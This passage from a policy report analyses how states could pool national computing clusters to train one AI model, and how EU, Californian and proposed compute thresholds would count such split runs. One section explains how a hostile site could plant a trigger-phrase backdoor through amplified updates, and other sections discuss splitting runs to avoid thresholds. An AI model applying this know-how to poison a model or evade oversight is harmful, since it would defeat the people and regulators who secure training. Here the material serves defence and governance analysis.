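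But American developers can copy efficient methods too, and they have more chips to apply them to. A final training run also follows many experiments, which need their own compute. Abecassis and colleagues accept that staying competitive takes continuous research and development as well as one good model, and they expect this will probably require much more investment. A coalition that borrowed its members' clusters for 100 days would have them only for the final run and would need to find compute for the experiments elsewhere.

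## What would states have to agree on to train one model together?

States would have to settle in advance most of the disputes that a company's managers can settle as they come up. Some of the techniques that would help have been tested in practice, but almost none of the contracts have been.

### Who holds the model?

In a data-parallel run, every site has a complete and current copy of the weights, so a thief needs to break into only one. If nine sites each have a 1% chance of losing the weights during the run and a tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. Without the tenth site it would be under 9%, so the partners might do better to leave out a badly protected cluster, even a large one.

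INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B did not have this problem, because their organisers published the weights. But a frontier model may be too dangerous to publish. Abecassis and colleagues point to Anthropic, which tightened security for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out serious risks from the model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

One precaution is to limit how fast data can leave a site. At 10 megabits per second, stealing the 2 TB of weights of a trillion-parameter model would take more than 18 days. But a site in a pooled run can't set its limit that low. In the earlier example it has to send about 4 Gbps, and at that speed 2 TB takes 67 minutes. The site can still block traffic to everyone except its partners, and compressing the training data it sends them more heavily would let it set a lower limit.

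This doesn't help if the thief is the state that owns the site. Some chips can keep data encrypted everywhere outside the processor, to stop even the operator from reading it. But Abecassis and colleagues, writing about rented machines abroad, treat hardware that can resist an owner with physical access as a future advance, and a partner's cluster poses the same problem.

The contract could set a minimum security standard and require an inspection before a site receives its first copy of the model. It would also have to specify who may use the finished model. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members could receive licences in proportion to the money, machines, data or staff they put in, much as the particle-physics laboratory CERN scales its members' contributions. Alternatively, a central body could run the model for everyone, or the members could publish it.

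A state that leaves partway through training keeps a working copy of the model. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, suggests that members of a joint AI project commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in a form they cannot take back if they leave. A state that left would lose those resources but still have its copy. Splitting the model so that no site holds all of it, as Protocol Models do, would prevent this, but the method has only worked on much smaller models.

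### Who can shut a member out?

Whoever controls the synchroniser can set a site's weight to zero, which stops the shared model from learning from that site. All-reduce and a divided synchroniser both avoid having a single operator. Both approaches work in tests, though in Google's test one company owned all the machines.

States that divide up the computation would still have to agree on who chooses the training text and the quorum rule, and on who decides what to do when the loss suddenly jumps. If every machine waits a day for ministers to agree, a 100-day run loses 1% of its computing time.

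Abecassis and colleagues warn that slow consensus has held back earlier international projects, so they want governments to oversee an appointed leadership that can act without their approval for each decision. Leicht proposes a similar arrangement, in which a senior official from each country would be the link to its government but no official would be in charge of technical work.

A contract could let the technical team exclude a site immediately on listed grounds, such as an outdated copy of the model, and require a vote of the members for any other exclusion. Covenant AI's validator applied this kind of listed rule in every round of a full training run, but nobody has tried deciding exclusions from a training run by a members' vote.

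A state excluded by another member would have some protection, because it would still have a full copy of the last merged model and could continue training it alone. Such full copies also make theft easier.

### What if a site sends harmful updates?

Faulty updates are fairly easy to handle. Suppose seven sites send an outer gradient of 0.08 for some parameter and a misconfigured eighth sends 8.00. The mean is 1.07, more than thirteen times what the other sites sent, but the median is still 0.08. Covenant AI's scaling of updates also limits their effect.

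A hostile site would keep its updates at a normal size. If it pushes one parameter by 0.01 in the same direction every round, averaging over eight sites reduces the push to 0.00125. But DiLoCo's outer momentum amplifies persistent movement up to sevenfold, which can raise the push to almost 0.009 per round. The other sites' updates would counteract the push if it made the model worse on their own text, but they would have no reason to counteract a backdoor that responds only to a phrase missing from that text.

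The partners could take the median for each parameter instead of the mean, which would remove a change that only one site is pushing for. But it would also remove much of what an honest site contributes. For example, if only one state has Finnish text, its updates will change parameters that the others leave alone. Honest sites' outer gradients are nearly perpendicular anyway, so it is normal for one site's gradient to differ from the rest.

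Audits would be more precise. Each site would log its starting parameters, data and random choices, and an inspector would repeat a random 2% of its rounds and check that the updates match. This adds 2% to the computation, and a site that falsified 100 rounds would have an 87% chance of being caught. Different types of chip give slightly different results, so the inspector would probably have to use the site's own machines. The inspector would also need to read the data, because a correct computation on poisoned text would pass the audit.

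Covenant AI's checks on contributors are good evidence that a run can withstand careless or lazy participants. A government intelligence service trying to plant a backdoor would be much harder to stop, and none of the runs described earlier was tested against such an attack. For now, the best protection is to choose partners who have little reason to attempt one.

### Does the data really stay at home?

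Even if each state keeps its text within its borders, every partner receives what the model learns from that text. Models sometimes reproduce passages that appear often in their training data, and a single site's update may reveal something about the data used to compute it.

*Secure aggregation* hides each site's update. In the earlier one-parameter example, two sites had outer gradients of 0.10 and 0.06. Suppose they agree on a secret number, 5.00, which the first adds and the second subtracts. They send 5.10 and −4.94, which still sum to 0.16, but an outsider cannot tell what either site contributed. With more than two sites, every pair can share a secret, so even the other members see only the total.

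This conflicts with the checks on harmful updates, because a validator can't test an update it can't see. It also complicates asynchronous training, since the secrets don't cancel if one site misses a merge. States would have to decide whether hiding their own updates from partners matters more to them than checking their partners' updates for harm.

The merged model can still reveal training data it has memorised. *Differential privacy* reduces this risk by limiting how much any one document can change the model and then adding random noise. The noise makes the model worse, and none of the DiLoCo experiments described earlier included it. States could instead agree to keep personal and secret records out of the training data, which would be simpler.

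GENCI, France's national agency for high-performance computing, and the University of Bristol are working together on training across borders without moving the data. Abecassis and colleagues say this work shows that countries can already pool computing capacity in this way. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article about their proposal on the OECD's AI site, uses the future tense, saying the collaboration "will focus on distributed and federated learning techniques". Neither source gives results from a completed run, so the collaboration is better evidence of interest in such training than of its feasibility.

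### Whose machines, and with whose permission?

A 100-day run takes up 27% of a machine's time for the year, far more than EuroHPC has granted for any single model. Governments would therefore have to order their computing centres to displace many scientists. Leicht proposes taking public supercomputers away from researchers until new clusters are ready.

Asynchronous training still worked when Google simulated a schedule with clusters that were available only part of the time, but the states would still need a contract that sets fixed dates, compensation for projects displaced by the run, and perhaps a spare site. The dates would probably still slip, because the partners would have to test the software on every machine before the run could start.

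Chip suppliers' governments can interfere too. Abecassis and colleagues observe that, in practice, getting enough computing power means using American-designed chips. LUMI's chips come from AMD rather than Nvidia, but they are also American-designed, so mixing the two suppliers would not remove the dependence. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Washington might respond to a coalition by attaching licence conditions to advanced chips or tightening the rules on their use in cloud contracts.

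The United States is also considering controls on using chips remotely from abroad. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) says the act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to American technology. In a pooled run, each cluster's own staff could operate it, and the clusters could exchange only parameters. It is unclear whether that would count as remote access, but having a central team log in to every machine would be more likely to.

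Brookings recommends buying from several suppliers, stockpiling chips and writing software that can move between systems. Leicht would go further and threaten to withhold the chip-making machines and materials that American companies need. Brookings rejects such threats because they would provoke the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. A training run on existing clusters would be less exposed to a ban on new sales, which would not switch off installed chips but would make them hard to replace.

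### The case for pooling

The economic argument is that training costs the same however many people later use the model, whereas the cost of running it grows with the number of users. The article on the OECD's site compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, though they caution that the method behind these figures is unreliable. Ten states could split the cost of such a run, at $660 million each, and then pay only for their own users.

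This is an argument for sharing the cost of a model, which the partners could still train in one place. Abecassis and colleagues propose a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states. They accept that concentrated computing power will keep a small performance advantage, and they also want to bring researchers together in a few places. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

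Andersson Lipcsey and Negele argue for using many sites. Besides easier access to electricity, they expect a political benefit. More countries would host a machine and share in the gains, countries outside the EU would be easier to bring in, and EuroHPC already provides some of the institutions. This is plausible for the decision on where to build. But partners in a split run would also have to agree on security, exclusion and audits across borders, which may be harder than agreeing on a host country.

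Their recommendations are mostly about preparation. They ask the EU to:

- assess spare capacity in the electricity grid and in cross-border fibre, publish a reference guide to AI infrastructure, and make it easier to connect data centres to the main fibre routes;
- speed up permits and grid connections, align the rules between countries, and approve a list of candidate sites in advance;
- clarify how laws on data protection and sovereignty apply when training-related data crosses borders within the EU;
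- have the European AI Office follow developments in distributed training.

Most of this would help any company that builds a data centre in Europe, so it would be worth doing even without a pooled run. A government could therefore follow all of the advice without committing any chips to a pooled run.

### Build, rent or stay out?

Leicht, who works at the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, doubts that his proposal will ever happen. He wrote it to show what a serious attempt at the frontier would cost a group of democracies, which he estimates at roughly $500 billion over four years. He warns that his estimates for chips and data centres could be far off.

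| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers, until the new clusters open | 25 |
| Energy supply and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

Existing national clusters appear only in the fifth row, as a stopgap. The main plan needs about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is 24 times the number of H100-equivalents RAND counts in Europe, and each Blackwell chip is faster than an H100.

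Putting all of these chips on one campus would remove most of the problems in this section, because the members would have only one site to guard and no synchroniser to disagree about. But the host country could cut off the other members, and few places could supply the 5 to 6 gigawatts that Leicht estimates the chips would need. He would therefore build in several countries, choosing some for how quickly they can build and others for their room to add capacity.

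His plan would still avoid many of the disputes, because one jointly funded organisation, run like a private company, would control the project. It would not have to borrow time from national computing centres once its own clusters opened, and it could impose one security standard. Common ownership may therefore matter more than a common location. States could get part of this benefit without building anything new by leasing their clusters to a joint company for the length of the run, although each government would still physically control its own site.

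Renting one large cluster would be simpler still. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus, so 100 days at that price would cost about $4.1 billion, or $410 million for each of ten states. The run would avoid the penalty for splitting, and governments would not have to exchange updates. However, an American company would hold the weights, and the US government could stop the run. Abecassis and colleagues would accept rented machines at the start but want the partnership to move away from them, because they consider the dependence dangerous.

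Other critics think these countries should not try to reach the AI frontier. Chatham House, a British think tank, states that the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader". It offers states four options: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge by combining several foreign suppliers with some domestic capacity. It sees joint models as one way to share. It thinks sharing works best among states that face common threats, trust one another and can enforce discipline, and that small groups may manage this more easily than the whole EU.

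That advice conflicts with a pooled run's need for chips. The Nordic countries might agree quickly, but Finland's LUMI is equivalent to only about 4,600 H100s. A coalition with enough computing power would need several large countries, probably including some that compete with one another in AI.

Brookings wants middle powers to concentrate on robotics and industrial AI, especially in hospitals, power grids and other places where it matters which country's law applies to the operator. It lists major training runs among the things they could share, but would rather they adapt a good American or Chinese open model than duplicate one "for symbolic reasons".

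Much of the disagreement depends on how reliable access to foreign models will be. That access can be cut off, at least temporarily. In June 2026, according to Brookings, a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

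Leicht argues against settling for a model somewhat behind the frontier. He says such a model will not protect anyone if foreign governments withhold the best systems, and that importing those systems is cheaper if they do not. Abecassis and colleagues reply, in effect, that even a partnership that fell short would be useful because it would attract researchers, build useful datasets and give governments more technical skill.

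Leicht's argument is too strong. A hospital that loses its foreign model needs a working replacement, which doesn't have to be the best in the world. But open models already meet much of this need, because nobody can recall a copy that a state has downloaded. Abecassis and colleagues point out, however, that some licences restrict military or commercial use, and that governments may stop the release of more dangerous models. The best reason for a pooled run on today's clusters is therefore to keep the ability to train a replacement if good open models stop appearing. A smaller and much cheaper run could preserve much of that ability.

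### What have governments actually agreed?

EuroHPC is the most developed arrangement. Its members jointly fund supercomputers and give projects time on them, which is different from joining the machines for one training run. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported in late October 2026 that Canada would join as part of a wider partnership with the European Commission. Membership could give Canadian researchers access to machines such as JUPITER.

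Brookings reports that on 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, rather than the five in earlier plans. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, about half of it from the EU, and hope to attract at least €20 billion in private investment. The EU had originally spoken of a €20 billion fund. If the Commission wants the option of a pooled run, the contracts for these sites would be a good place to reserve computing time and set common security rules, since both will be harder to add later.

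Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI in Munich on 14 February 2026 and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le Canada et l'Allemagne signent une déclaration d'intention commune* (2026) lists the aims as better computing infrastructure, faster research and commercialisation, and the training of skilled people. By the time the two ministers met again in Berlin in November, both countries had announced investment in LawZero, a Canadian organisation working on safe-by-design AI, and support for the Canadian company Cohere after its merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026), the German minister described the approach as "pooling our research and business capabilities",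 but the announcements do not mention pooling clusters.

Some countries may have commitments that conflict with training a model together. The EU, Japan and South Korea have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department that would tell countries they cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters, which first reported the letter, could not establish whether the department would send it. The letter seems to be aimed at a Chinese organisation, but a coalition of middle powers that trained its own frontier model could fit the same description.

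According to NVIDIA's March announcement (2026), the Nemotron Coalition's model will train on DGX Cloud, the company's own cloud service, and members will contribute data, evaluations and specialist knowledge. The announcement refers to shared "expertise, data and compute", which sounds like a pooled run, but it does not mention any member's cluster. NVIDIA now lists twelve members, all of them companies. Two of them, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have trained models over the internet, but the joint work still takes place on DGX Cloud. In December, NVIDIA announced that the first model in the new family, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027.

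As of early December 2026, no states are known to have trained a model together, and none of these governments has announced a plan to do so. The closest example is still the small model that researchers trained across LUMI, Snellius and Frontier.

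## Which compute thresholds would apply to a run split among facilities?

Under the EU's AI Act, a pooled run would count as one run wherever its chips were, because the law's threshold depends on the total compute that goes into a model. A rule based on the size of a single cluster could miss the same run entirely. Laws and proposals set limits on four different things:

- *Per-run thresholds* depend on the total FLOP used to train a model.
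- *Per-facility thresholds* depend on how many FLOP per second one site or connected cluster can do at most.
- *Holdings limits* depend on how many AI chips one owner or country has.
- *Chip limits* depend on the performance of an individual chip.

A threshold on total compute and a threshold on computing speed can give different results even when a run stays at one facility. At the speed EUROPA measured, JUPITER alone would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 18.5 days, although it has only a quarter of the speed the United States once set as its per-facility threshold.

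### Thresholds for a whole run

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This wording does not refer to where the chips are, how many sites there are or who owns them. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also apply the rules for high-impact models to a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact.

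Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In a pooled run, the duty to protect infrastructure would presumably cover every site that holds a copy of the weights. Publishing the model would not remove any of these duties.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The EU amended the act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but it did not defer the duties for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may be out of date. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming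 test* reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has a threshold ten times as high. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", a count that includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Like the AI Act, SB 53 sets no condition on where the computation takes place.

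### How the EU would add up the sites

The AI Act gives little detail on how to count FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide more. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Under one of their rules, which fits DiLoCo almost exactly, a developer that makes a model by averaging several sets of weights must count the compute used to train all of them. A developer whose eight sites average their copies every few hundred steps would therefore have to count the compute for every inner step at all eight sites.

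Providers can count the operations from the model's design or from the hardware. For the first method, the guidelines give the usual formula of 6 × N × D. For the second, providers multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and time. For a mix of chips, the peak speed is an average weighted by the number of each type. If sites join and leave, the provider does the hardware calculation for each period and adds the results. For example, eight JUPITER-sized machines that trained for 60 days, followed by six that trained for another 40, would supply 720 machine-days. At EUROPA's measured speed, that is 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

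Computation at sites that only generate answers for reinforcement learning would count too. The guidelines include the computation used to produce training data that is not public, even if the developer later discards some of that data. In the INTELLECT-2 run, counting only the training cluster would have missed more than four fifths of the total computation.

When counting compute toward a threshold, providers can leave out tests that only diagnose the model and failed experiments that taught the researchers something but did not feed into the model. If the partners repeated 2% of each other's rounds to check for cheating, they could probably leave out that compute as well.

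The threshold counts all the compute used in a split run, including the extra compute needed because splitting is less efficient. By Epoch AI's rule, eight sites need 1.5 times as much compute as one site to train an equally good model. A split run therefore reaches the threshold with a slightly weaker model than a run on one campus would.

Splitting a run into successive stages may avoid the rules more easily than splitting it among facilities. Suppose one state trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes it, and another trains it further with 0.25 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.15 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold. But under the guidelines, someone who modifies another provider's model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original compute, and the second state used 28%. It is therefore unclear whether either state would have to notify the Commission. This would not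 work if the second state was acting on behalf of the first, because the Commission would treat both stages as the development of one model. States that had signed a contract to train a model together would have trouble claiming that the stages were separate.

### Who would have to comply?

When several organisations develop a model for a consortium and the consortium then offers it in the EU, the provider under the guidelines is usually the consortium's coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself. The Commission decides case by case. The act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so states would not be exempt merely because they are states. A contract for a pooled run should therefore name the provider and require every site to give the provider the figures it needs.

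Because providers reserve their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The estimate can be off by up to 30%.

These duties depend on someone placing the model on the EU market, which includes giving it away in the course of a commercial activity. Internal use that affects people's rights can also count, as it might if a tax office used the model to select people for investigation. The location of the chips makes no difference. A model trained entirely in Canada and Japan would fall under the act once its provider offered it in the EU, while a model trained in Germany and never put on the market might not.

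California's definition of a developer fits a pooled run less well. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use more than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If eight members each supplied 0.54 × 10²⁶ operations, the model would be well above the threshold, but each member could argue that it had used too little to be the developer. A court might reject this argument and treat the joint body as the developer. It is also unclear how far a Californian law could reach a group of foreign governments, or whether a public budget would count as revenue.

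### Thresholds for a single facility

The best-known per-facility threshold is no longer in force. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power to the US government. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

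- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- they were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s";
- they had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that two machines could belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links connected them, even without a direct link. But all the machines had to be in one data centre, so two sites in different cities could not count as one reportable cluster, however fast the link between them. The order also had a per-run threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which did not depend on location. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

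The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, has proposed a much stricter threshold in a draft treaty to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the definition of the clusters that states would have to register and open to monitoring: any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 Gbps in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". MIRI has since added a memory limit to catch secret networks of smaller clusters.

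The EO's conditions all had to be met, whereas any one of MIRI's is enough. MIRI's definition would treat eight national clusters exchanging 7 Gbps each as one cluster because they work together, even though they are in different places and the links between any two might stay below 25 Gbps. It would also cover each cluster separately, since a JUPITER-sized machine is 1,500 times over the limit.

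A related proposal would make cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required this when a customer used enough to train a model covered by the bill. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that evaders can learn from such a rule how to avoid it. A customer who needed 10²⁶ FLOP could buy a quarter from each of four companies, and none of them would have to check the customer's identity. The article is right about this type of rule, but its title overstates the point, because the customer's training run would still cross a per-run threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

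No per-facility threshold based on training capacity appears to be in force in the EU or the United States at the end of 2026. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report on their energy use. A machine like JUPITER far exceeds that level, but so do many data centres that train no AI models.

### Limits on holdings and on chips

The clearest example of a holdings limit is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 but which never took effect. It would have capped how much AI computing power most countries could import from American suppliers, with exemptions for 18 allies, including Germany. Each of the other countries could have imported chips with a *total processing performance* of up to 790 million through 2027, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days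 before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule.

Pooling clusters doesn't affect whether a country is under a cap like this, because the chips stay where they are. Eight countries with 24,000 H100-equivalents each would all be below the cap, although together they would have almost four times as many chips as any one of them could import. If they leased their clusters to a joint company, a per-owner limit might apply to the company, depending on whether leased chips counted as its own.

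The main US chip limit is also based on total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. The US export rules of October 2023 set the limit at 4,800, and exporters need a licence to send chips above it to China and certain other countries. Nvidia's older A100, which scores 4,992, is also over the limit. The rule applies to each chip at export, so it doesn't matter whether the chip later trains a model alone or together with distant chips.

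### Eight machines in one run

Suppose eight states each contribute a machine like JUPITER and declare that they will train one model for 100 days. The case is hypothetical because eight such machines would have 192,000 H100-equivalents, more than RAND counts in all of Europe.

Each machine has 24,000 chips that can do 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits:

24,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 0.24 × 10²⁰ per second

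The eight sites had a combined capacity of 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second, almost twice the executive order's reporting threshold. Even if the order had still been in force, no site would have had to report its cluster.

The run itself would be far above both per-run thresholds. At EUROPA's measured speed, each machine would do about 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so the run would total 4.3 × 10²⁶.

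| Rule | What it limits | Eight-machine run | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | Run | 43 times the threshold, which it passes on the third day | In force |
| California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations | Run | 4.3 times the threshold, but unclear who the developer is | In force |
| Executive Order 14110, 10²⁰ operations per second | Facility | Each site at 24% of the threshold | Revoked in 2025 |
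| MIRI's draft treaty, 16 H100-equivalents | Facility or network | Each site at 1,500 times the limit | Proposal |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 790 million | Country's imports | Each country at 48% of the cap, if not exempt | Abandoned in 2025 |
| US export rules, 4,800 | Chip | Each chip at 3.3 times the limit | In force |

The facility result depends on how one counts an operation. The executive order did not specify whether to use the speed at 16 bits, 8 bits, or the 64 bits used in supercomputer rankings. It also did not specify whether to include the extra speed from *sparsity*, a feature that lets some chips skip half of the multiplications when enough of the values are zero. Manufacturers often advertise this higher speed, though ordinary training rarely reaches it.

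| Way of counting | One machine, operations per second | Eight machines |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | About 0.01 × 10²⁰ | About 0.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 16-bit | 0.24 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 8-bit | 0.48 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 0.95 × 10²⁰ | 7.6 × 10²⁰ |

A single machine stays below the 10²⁰ threshold in every row, but in the last row it would need only about 5% more chips to exceed it. At 64 bits, even the eight machines together are far below the threshold. An owner who wanted to avoid reporting would therefore have had good reason to choose a definition that gave a lower figure.

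Precision matters much less for the run. The Commission counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so the total changes only if lower precision lets the chips do more operations in the same time. If switching to 8 bits made training 7% faster, as in PyTorch's test, the run would do 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 4.3 × 10²⁶. A provider using the hardware formula has to use the peak speed and utilisation for the same precision. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak would double the answer.

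Total processing performance avoids most of this problem. An H100 does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, but each 8-bit operation counts for half as much, so the score is 15,840 either way. MIRI's definition gives its limit both in this form and as a 16-bit speed.

### What regulators would no longer see

A run that several governments announce would be easy to find, because parliaments would vote on its budget and researchers would notice that their supercomputers were busy for months. The lack of a single large facility to watch matters more when someone wants to hide a run. Kryś and colleagues note that governments have found large single sites attractive to regulate because they are easy to detect and belong to only a few companies. If a developer divides a run among several cloud providers, the amount of data each part sends and the addresses it contacts might reveal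 the run, but only if the providers share that information.

The executive order's facility threshold was a weak check even on unsplit runs. At 30% utilisation, a single cluster just below that threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second could exceed the order's per-run threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 39 days. The developer would then have had to report the model, even though the cluster was too small to be reportable.

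MIRI's limit is low enough to avoid this. A cluster equivalent to 16 H100s would need about 67 years to do 10²⁵ FLOP, so an evader would have to combine many of them. About 240 such clusters could do it in 100 days, and matching the eight-machine run would take at least 12,000. The draft treaty forbids such a network, but MIRI concedes that inspectors who found one small cluster might be unable to prove it was part of a larger network.

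Chip counts are more reliable when a run is split among facilities, because each chip counts once regardless of what it is connected to. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many data centres work as one. But an inspector cannot determine what a chip is training from its location.

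The AI Act's threshold would still apply to a hidden run, but the Commission relies on the provider to report it. If the provider didn't report the run and then sold the model in the EU, the model's abilities might raise suspicion. The Commission could then classify the model as a systemic risk and fine the provider, but the training would already be over.

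## How could compute rules be adapted to split runs?

Regulators could change what their thresholds count, collect better information about chips and their users, or limit what the hardware can do. If states announce a pooled run, revised thresholds and a joint declaration would mostly be enough. The more intrusive measures come mainly from proposals for a treaty banning large training runs, whose designers have to assume that some governments would cheat.

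### Counting clusters together

Executive Order 14110 counted only machines in the same data centre. A new rule could instead add up all the clusters that one owner controls, or all the clusters used in one training run.

Adding up capacity by owner is easy to check from company records. But a cloud company would have to report the total capacity of sites that it rents to unrelated customers, and the rule would miss a pooled run in which eight states own one machine each. Adding up capacity by run would catch that case. The eight machines in the earlier example together have almost twice the order's threshold speed, so all eight owners would have had to report. Owners who train alone would have no new duties.

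MIRI's draft treaty already adds up chips that work together over a network, but proving that they do is difficult. States that pool their clusters would sign a contract, which would serve as proof. The rule could apply from the date of signature, so that the regulator learns of the run before it starts. In a secret project, the regulator would need other evidence.

The same change would fix California's definition of a developer. If the law counted the combined operations of everyone who jointly trains a model, no participant could argue that its own share was too small.

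### A memory limit beside the speed limit

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates by simulation that distributed training could pass the compute thresholds in existing laws and proposals using only clusters too small to need registration, though at a steeply rising cost. MIRI, where Rahman works, has responded by adding a memory limit to its draft treaty. States would have to register any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

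Memory matters because each copy of the model has to fit on the chips that train it. Some chips have much more memory for their speed than others, so some unregistered clusters could hold far larger models under a speed limit alone. JUPITER's chips have 96 GB each and are about as fast as an H100. An owner of such chips would have to register on reaching 17 chips under the speed limit, or 14 under the memory limit.

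The amendment would make a secret network more expensive but not prevent one. MIRI said in April 2026 that the amendment would nearly double the cost of training a frontier-scale model on such a network. Rahman's paper, published in May, puts the increase at about 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. By both estimates, the network would need about five times as many clusters, which would give inspectors and whistleblowers more chances to find it.

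Rahman expects little burden on lawful users, since workstations with four to eight graphics processors and Nvidia's 640 GB servers stay below the limit. But by the paper's figures, Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have 192 GB each and are more than twice as fast as an H100, so a server with eight of them, a common number, exceeds both limits. A university that replaced one old server with a new one might have to register it. The amendment changes nothing for national clusters, because JUPITER has almost 1,800 times as much memory as the limit allows.

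### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register records who owns each chip and where it is. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could build one with existing technology. Inspectors would count the chips at each site by their unique identifiers, then install cameras and monitor the entrances so that no chip could leave unnoticed.

Remote checks could also verify a chip's location. Servers in known places would send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Given the speed of light in fibre, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. The result is imprecise, which gives the owner some privacy, but it would show whether a chip sold to Finland had ended up on another continent.

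Each chip would sign its answer with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think such checks are two to four years away and doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough. For chips already in use, they suggest enclosing each chip and a separate secure processor in a tamper-proof case. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

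In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) wants new chips to work only while they can prove where they are. This would make the checks much harder to avoid, but a national cluster would then depend on whoever runs the location servers. States that built their clusters to be independent of foreign suppliers might find that unacceptable. Barnett would also limit direct sales to small buyers and offer them cloud access instead. This would keep chips in a few large data centres, but universities and startups would lose control of their own hardware.

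New chips are much easier to register than those already sold. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so Barnett wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated and to restrict exports of chip-making equipment. Among chips already sold, smuggled ones are especially hard to trace, and some states may refuse to let inspectors into military sites.

### Customer checks and shared records

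Cloud companies own much of the world's computing capacity, and one customer can rent from several of them. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose that each company verify its customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, identifying customers by code numbers instead of names. The records would then be checked for jobs that belong to the same customer or exchange a lot of data, and the compute used by those jobs would be added up.

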